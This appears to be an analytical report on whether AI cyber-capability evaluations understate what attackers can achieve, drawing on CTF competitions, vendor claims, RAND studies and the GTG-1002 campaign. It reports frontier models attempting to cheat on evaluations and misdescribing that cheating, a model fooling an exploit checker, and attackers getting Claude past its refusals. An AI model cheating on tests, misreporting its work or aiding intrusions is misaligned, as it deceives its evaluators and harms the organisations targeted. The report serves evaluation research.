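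According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its staff review transcripts by hand for all published capability tests and know of no successful cheating in the published results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Relying on a model's account of its own work was therefore as poor a check for AISI as it had been for GTG-1002.

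Blocking internet access removes many of these shortcuts, but real attackers have that access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that full access may sometimes be the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum ability. For cyber tests, CAISI let agents install software and visit approved sites. Its rules for CVE-Bench forbid agents from looking up exploit code for the flaw being tested. That makes sense for a test of whether a model can write an exploit, but an attacker would use the published code.

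New puzzles avoid this trade-off. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents running GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in live competitions whose solutions nobody had published. The agents solved 6.3 percent of the challenges, compared with 14.4 percent on the older NYU CTF benchmark. The live challenges may have been harder, so memorised solutions probably explain only part of the gap.

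### How each check biases the comparison

The checks distort a comparison between attackers and evaluators in different directions:

| Check | Main error | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flag match alone | Accepts exposed, remembered and looked-up flags | Overstates the skill evaluators got from the model |
| Effect on a target server | Accepts the right effect from the wrong cause | Overstates the skill evaluators got |
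| Strict transcript audit | Can reject valid solutions that leave little evidence | Understates the skill evaluators got |
| Restricted internet access | Blocks research that an attacker could do | Understates what an attacker could achieve |
| Callback | Confirms the exploit, but not the value of what lies behind it | Little bias for a single exploit |
| Human review | Adds the operator's judgement to the result | Overstates what attackers got from the model alone |

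Correcting for shortcuts would lower many benchmark scores and make any advantage the attackers had look larger, but correcting for the operators' help would make it look smaller. In Milner and colleagues' data, the correction for shortcuts is about 12 points for one harness, and open web access could make it larger. Nobody has measured the correction for operators' help in a campaign like GTG-1002's. That help probably matters most in long intrusions, where one early decision can determine whether hours of later work are useful.

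The second correction is appropriate only for measuring what the model can do alone. A safety test is meant to measure what an attacker could do with the model, so it should include the operator's contribution.

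## Evidence on whether outsiders get more from a model than its evaluators

The cleanest comparison would test an attacker's framework and an evaluator's harness with the same model on the same tasks. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind. The available evidence comes from public competitions, a security company's account of its own product, two RAND studies and the 2025 campaigns. In much of it, outsiders got more from a model than a published test had, but the model, the tasks or the people usually changed along with the harness.

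### Low scores that later teams raised

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples of early cyber tests that badly underestimated the models they tested. Petrov and Volkov work for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

Meta's 2024 test suite, CyberSecEval 2, originally reported success rates of 5 percent on buffer overflows and 24 percent on advanced memory corruption, both flaws in how programs handle memory. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, then raised those rates to 100 and 76 percent by making straightforward changes to the agent.

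The other example is InterCode-CTF, the set of high-school puzzles that Wei and colleagues later used. Its 2023 paper reported success rates of up to 40 percent. Palisade's own researchers reached 92 percent with GPT-4o after five weeks of work. Petrov and Volkov attribute both scores to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May 2024, so the 40 percent probably came from an older one. If so, the better harness explains only part of the gain.

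These past examples are a poor guide to the size of the current gap, because AISI now allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Some of the gains may also come from tuning the agents to the benchmarks.

### Outside teams in open competitions

Petrov and Volkov propose paying outsiders to do the elicitation. In March 2025, Palisade ran AI tracks at two CTF competitions with Hack The Box, a security training company. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams, and 3,994 teams solved at least one.

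The ranks below come from the May 2025 version of the paper and differ from those in the earlier version. A dash means the agent did not enter.

| Agent | Who entered it | Work on the harness | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up | About 500 hours | 19 of 20, rank 20 | 20 of 62, rank 859 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | Ready-made, with prompts for CTFs | 19 of 20, rank 21 | 5 of 62, rank 2,496 |
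| FCT | A frontier AI lab | Not reported | 19 of 20, rank 30 | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 17 hours | 19 of 20, rank 33 | – |
| Cyagent | Academic researchers | Not reported | 18 of 20, rank 34 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | Not reported | 14 of 20, rank 65 | – |
| React&Plan | Palisade | Palisade's earlier research harness | 14 of 20, rank 66 | 2 of 62, rank 3,199 |
| Aider | Palisade | Not reported | – | 3 of 62, rank 2,953 |

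The best agent therefore finished in the top 5 percent of registered teams in the first competition and roughly the top 10 percent in the second. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it finished in the top 13 and 21 percent, respectively. The comparison with those teams is fairer because many registered teams may never have played.

The first competition was too easy to separate the best agents. Four of them each solved 19 challenges, so speed decided their order. *CAI* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that their agent was active for only three hours and captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. Palisade underestimated even its own agent, React&Plan. It had chosen challenges that it expected React&Plan to solve about half the time, and React&Plan solved 70 percent of them.

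The agents' scores also had little to do with how much work went into building them. Claude Code with some CTF prompts did as well as a framework that took 500 hours to build, and both finished ahead of the frontier lab's team. Outsiders clearly matched insiders on these puzzles, but the best agents all hit the ceiling, so the competition can't show whether outsiders would beat insiders.

The agents' results differed much more on Cyber Apocalypse, which was harder. CAI solved 32 percent of the challenges and Palisade's Claude Code 8 percent. Petrov and Volkov blame their harness, because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines and they had not designed it to do that. It could still attempt around 20 challenges, so the missing feature probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The paper also doesn't name the models behind the two agents. Even so,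 a tester who had only Palisade's harness would have recorded a quarter of the score an outside team reached, partly because of an ordinary design choice.

Open competitions are cheap for organizers partly because others have already covered the development costs. CAI's $750 prize comes to $1.50 for each hour its developers spent on the framework, which they presumably built to use beyond that one weekend. Palisade invited nine companies that build offensive AI, but none took part, so some of the best harnesses may be missing from the results.

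Anthropic has entered Claude in cyber competitions to test it. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude often placed in the top 25 percent but lagged behind the best human teams on the toughest challenges. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that Claude needed minimal human help and that its success surprised Anthropic's red team. Their surprise suggests that professional evaluators can underestimate a model, though it isn't a measurement of the gap between what evaluators and outsiders get from one.

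An AI system's rank also depends heavily on the competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a system that placed in the top 3 percent of a high-school competition in 2025 and solved nothing in a professional one. The report's summary also appears to merge two competitions. It credits one agent with finding 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software and with placing in the top 5 percent of over 400 mostly human teams. The rank and number of teams match the AI vs. Humans competition, which used puzzles, but the report's main text attributes the 77 percent to an AI system in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

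*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Hack The Box's results from a more recent three-day competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, and among elite teams the figure was 4.1 times. Less-skilled teams did worse with AI than experienced teams did. Teams presumably chose whether to use agents, so some of the difference may reflect which teams chose to use them. If the pattern is real, though, a skilled group like GTG-1002 would gain more from the same model than a typical test subject.

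### GPT-5 in XBOW's system

XBOW sells an automated penetration-testing system. In August 2025, the week after GPT-5 came out, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) claimed in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the model was much better at hacking than OpenAI's tests had suggested. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as the earlier model o3 on CTFs and could not complete any of the company's cyber ranges unaided, even the easy ones.

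XBOW had previously run its system on a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. It replaced them with GPT-5 and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The company reports these results:

- The pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent.
- The agent broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. The targets came from HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite hackers to look for flaws.
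- The median number of steps needed to write an exploit fell from 24 to 17.
- False alarms fell from 18 percent to none in one category, flaws that let an outsider read files. In another category, GPT-5 occasionally fooled the program that checks exploits.

These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and no outside party has confirmed them. The "doubling" in the title fits the results on live targets better than those on the benchmark, where the pass rate rose by a factor of about 1.4.

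The comparison also doesn't measure an elicitation gap. XBOW and OpenAI each changed the model and kept their own harness. To measure the gap, somebody would have to run GPT-5 in both harnesses on the same tasks, but XBOW tested mostly on flaws in web applications, while OpenAI used general CTFs and simulated networks.

One detail does support XBOW's argument. De Moor and Ziegler write that they had little success with o3 in their system, but that GPT-5 was the best model they had tried. The two models scored about the same in OpenAI's tests. If both accounts are right, a harness can hide a real difference between models. But XBOW gives no score for o3, so the size of that difference is unknown.

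XBOW attributes its results to tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a coordinator that tracks what they have learned. GTG-1002's framework divided the work similarly. But an outsider may not need all of these components. Dhakal and colleagues later found that unmodified Codex with GPT-5 solved 67.3 percent of XBOW's public benchmark in a single pass. De Moor and Ziegler don't say how closely their internal benchmark resembles the public one, so the 79 percent isn't directly comparable.

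As de Moor and Ziegler acknowledge, OpenAI's system card had already described the scores as likely "lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could raise them. The card also concludes that GPT-5 did not meet OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk, which a lower bound can't support on its own.

*Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, by Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, gives a more mixed picture. GPT-5 planned and executed multi-step attacks better than earlier models, and some of its solutions were clean and creative. But it sometimes identified the right path and then dismissed it as unlikely to work. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was not yet a dependable offensive tool. XBOW's results are compatible with this, since a system that sends many agents at a target and checks each exploit can make good use of an undependable model.

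### The same challenges with a chatbot and with an agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes RAND's first study, a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned to test how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, who had up to eight hours and could use the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots.

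RAND later summarised the result as statistically insignificant uplift. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among those with a technical background. The chatbots may still have been of some use, since a trial of this size can easily miss a small benefit when nearly everyone fails a challenge with or without AI.

In the second study, Claude Code with models from 2026 solved all of the same challenges. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. It also expects novices to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

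The later study used newer models, and it used an agent instead of a person typing questions into a chatbot. Running the August 2025 models in Claude Code would have separated the effects of these two changes. Other results suggest that the agent mattered a lot. GPT-5, also released that month, solved most of XBOW's public tasks in Codex, but the comparison is loose because the tasks were different.

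In RAND's trial, which started in the same month that Anthropic detected GTG-1002, novices with chatbots made almost no progress. GTG-1002, a well-resourced group with a coding agent, was breaking into companies and government agencies. The two results don't conflict, because the people and tools were different, but treating the trial as a measure of what any attacker could do with that year's models would have meant badly underestimating the risk.

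In the second study, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. RAND treats this mainly as a real-world danger, because an agent might exploit what earlier intruders left behind. Evaluators also need to reset the target fully between runs, or the second model's result will look better than it should.

### Whether the campaigns prove that evaluations under-elicit

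The news of GTG-1002 led some readers to conclude that developers' safety documents understate what their models can do. *baybar's shortform* made this argument in November 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 relayed feedback from red teamers that the model was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Anthropic then reported a campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

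The dates seem to make this worse. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so the attackers presumably used an older model, such as Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on the company's cyber tests than any earlier Anthropic model. If an older model could carry out the campaign, baybar reasons, then Sonnet 4.5 could too, and the card was wrong.

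The weak step in this argument is how it interprets "mostly autonomous". Anthropic's percentage is the model's share of tactical work in an operation where people chose the targets and approved each escalation. The red teamers may have meant that the model couldn't run such an operation without those people, in which case both statements are true. A commenter replying to baybar points out that Anthropic plausibly knew about the campaign when it wrote the card and didn't count it as mostly autonomous. The commenter agrees that the card undersold the model. They also find the wording of the cyber threshold in Anthropic's safety policy vague, but read it as describing more sophisticated attacks than this one.

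A narrower version of baybar's argument holds up better. The card's sentence described how the model performed when the testers used it, and it would have misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what attackers could do. In January 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of the set-ups an adversary might use, and that adversaries might develop more effective ones.

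Anthropic cited GTG-2002's extortion scheme, espionage against telecommunications infrastructure, and models' progress in security work as evidence of an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. It has not treated the misuse it found as contradicting its evaluations. Anthropic's reading of the general trend is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether any particular test score was too low.

Outsiders don't always get more than evaluators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's own evaluation. No human directed them, and they may have got further on their own than any attacker's agents had at the time. Most of them ran on an internal research model that attackers couldn't use, so this isn't a fair test of the harness either.

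### Simple techniques at scale

Another reply to baybar accepts that Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't carry out advanced operations, but argues that this gives little reassurance. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, which are not hard to learn. An attacker who can run them competently against many organisations will find some with weak defences. On this view, a test of difficult hacking could be accurate and still miss the risk.

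Several security specialists made a similar point. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*) that the attacks were trivial and that what frightened him was the largely self-driven orchestration. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, thinks an AI agent replaced the human who would normally operate existing tools. If so, the only new problem for defenders would be having much less time to respond.

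Lukošiūtė and Swanda assess what a model can do separately from how often attackers will use it and how much harm they will cause, which helps explain why capability scores can miss this. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, lets them pursue many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection, even if the underlying model can't solve harder puzzles.

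They also show that tests can overstate how much attackers gain from a model. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Writing emails was probably never what limited scammers. A high test score can therefore mean little if attackers lack something else.

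The FortiGate campaign of early 2026 fits the simple-techniques argument well, because the actor relied on weak passwords and mostly failed at anything harder. GTG-1002 fits less well, because Claude also wrote exploits and moved through internal networks. GTG-10007, which used agents to look for previously unknown flaws, hardly fits at all. The argument is stronger for the campaigns of 2025 than for the most capable groups of 2026.

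The difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully excuse the evaluators of 2025. GPT-5 had failed on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which test long chains of ordinary steps, so difficulty can't be the only reason why such a test would miss an attack like GTG-1002's. It may matter more that GPT-5 was tested unaided, while GTG-1002's agents had both a framework and people to help them. With the Incalmo toolkit, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks, which shows how much software alone could change the result.

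### Doubts about what the attackers achieved

Other specialists doubted Anthropic's account itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while other users got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations.

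The 90 percent is the share of the campaign's work that the agent did, but Tentler treats it as a success rate. An agent can do that much of the work and still fail most of the time, and GTG-1002 breached only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The attackers also had to deal with hallucinations, so Anthropic's account is closer to Tentler's own experience than he suggests.

People other than the attackers have also gotten this kind of work out of a model. Singer and colleagues had done it in simulated networks, and ARTEMIS did it on a real university network. These teams had built harnesses for the purpose, which most users don't do. RAND's participants had only a chatbot, and their experience was much more like the one Tentler describes.

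He has a point about obstruction, however. Claude Code refused the task when Lin and colleagues tried to use it on the university network with permission, while GTG-1002 got it to cooperate for a time. An honest tester can therefore get less from a model than a dishonest user, unless the developer supplies a version without safeguards.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the 90 percent figure was hard to believe, and that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Anthropic had already argued, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), that human hackers could not have matched the speed of the requests. But scripts can also send several requests per second, so speed doesn't distinguish a capable agent from conventional automation. Singer and colleagues' results are better evidence against her view, since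 a conventional attack program failed on simulated networks where Sonnet 4 with Incalmo usually succeeded.

Another complaint was that nobody could check the report. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders use to look for an intruder in their own systems. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a marketing stunt. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

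Indicators of compromise would have helped confirm the intrusions, but an attacker's network address doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the next step. The model version, token totals and success rates that Anthropic left out would be better evidence about elicitation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, but it also has an interest in its safety tests looking reliable, and an attack that seemed to exceed those tests' results doesn't help with that.

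Most of the sceptics still thought AI helped attackers. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University considered the autonomy overstated, but told Live Science that the need to correct false findings and the small number of successful intrusions seemed believable. Heise notes that even HexStrike AI needs intensive human intervention and expertise. If these doubts are right, GTG-1002's operators did more than Anthropic could see, and the campaign is weaker evidence that evaluators had missed something in the model.

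### The missing run on a benchmark

Running GTG-1002's framework on a benchmark would settle much of this disagreement, but the framework isn't public. A limited search found no such run for it or for any other framework that attackers are known to have used. Some of the other frameworks, such as PentAGI, are public, so evaluators could test them without help from Anthropic.

In the nearest published work, *Synthetic APTs* (2026), researchers imitated attackers' behaviour instead of using their software. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced and patient attacker, often a state.) They instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like particular hacking groups in a cyber range, and the agents carried out whole campaigns, from reconnaissance to data theft.

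Each range also had an AI defender, which the researchers activated 30 minutes before the attacker. The defender let them measure how long the attacker could work before triggering a response, which of its actions were easiest to notice and whether it could continue once the defender reacted. Sessions ended in either full compromise or a stalemate. This setup is closer to a real intrusion than AISI's ranges without defenders, but the researchers ran the agents in their own harness, so the results can't show how much an attacker's framework adds.

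Both the attacker's framework and the evaluator's harness would also have to be run with and without a skilled operator. Otherwise a higher score for the attacker's set-up could come from the person supervising it.
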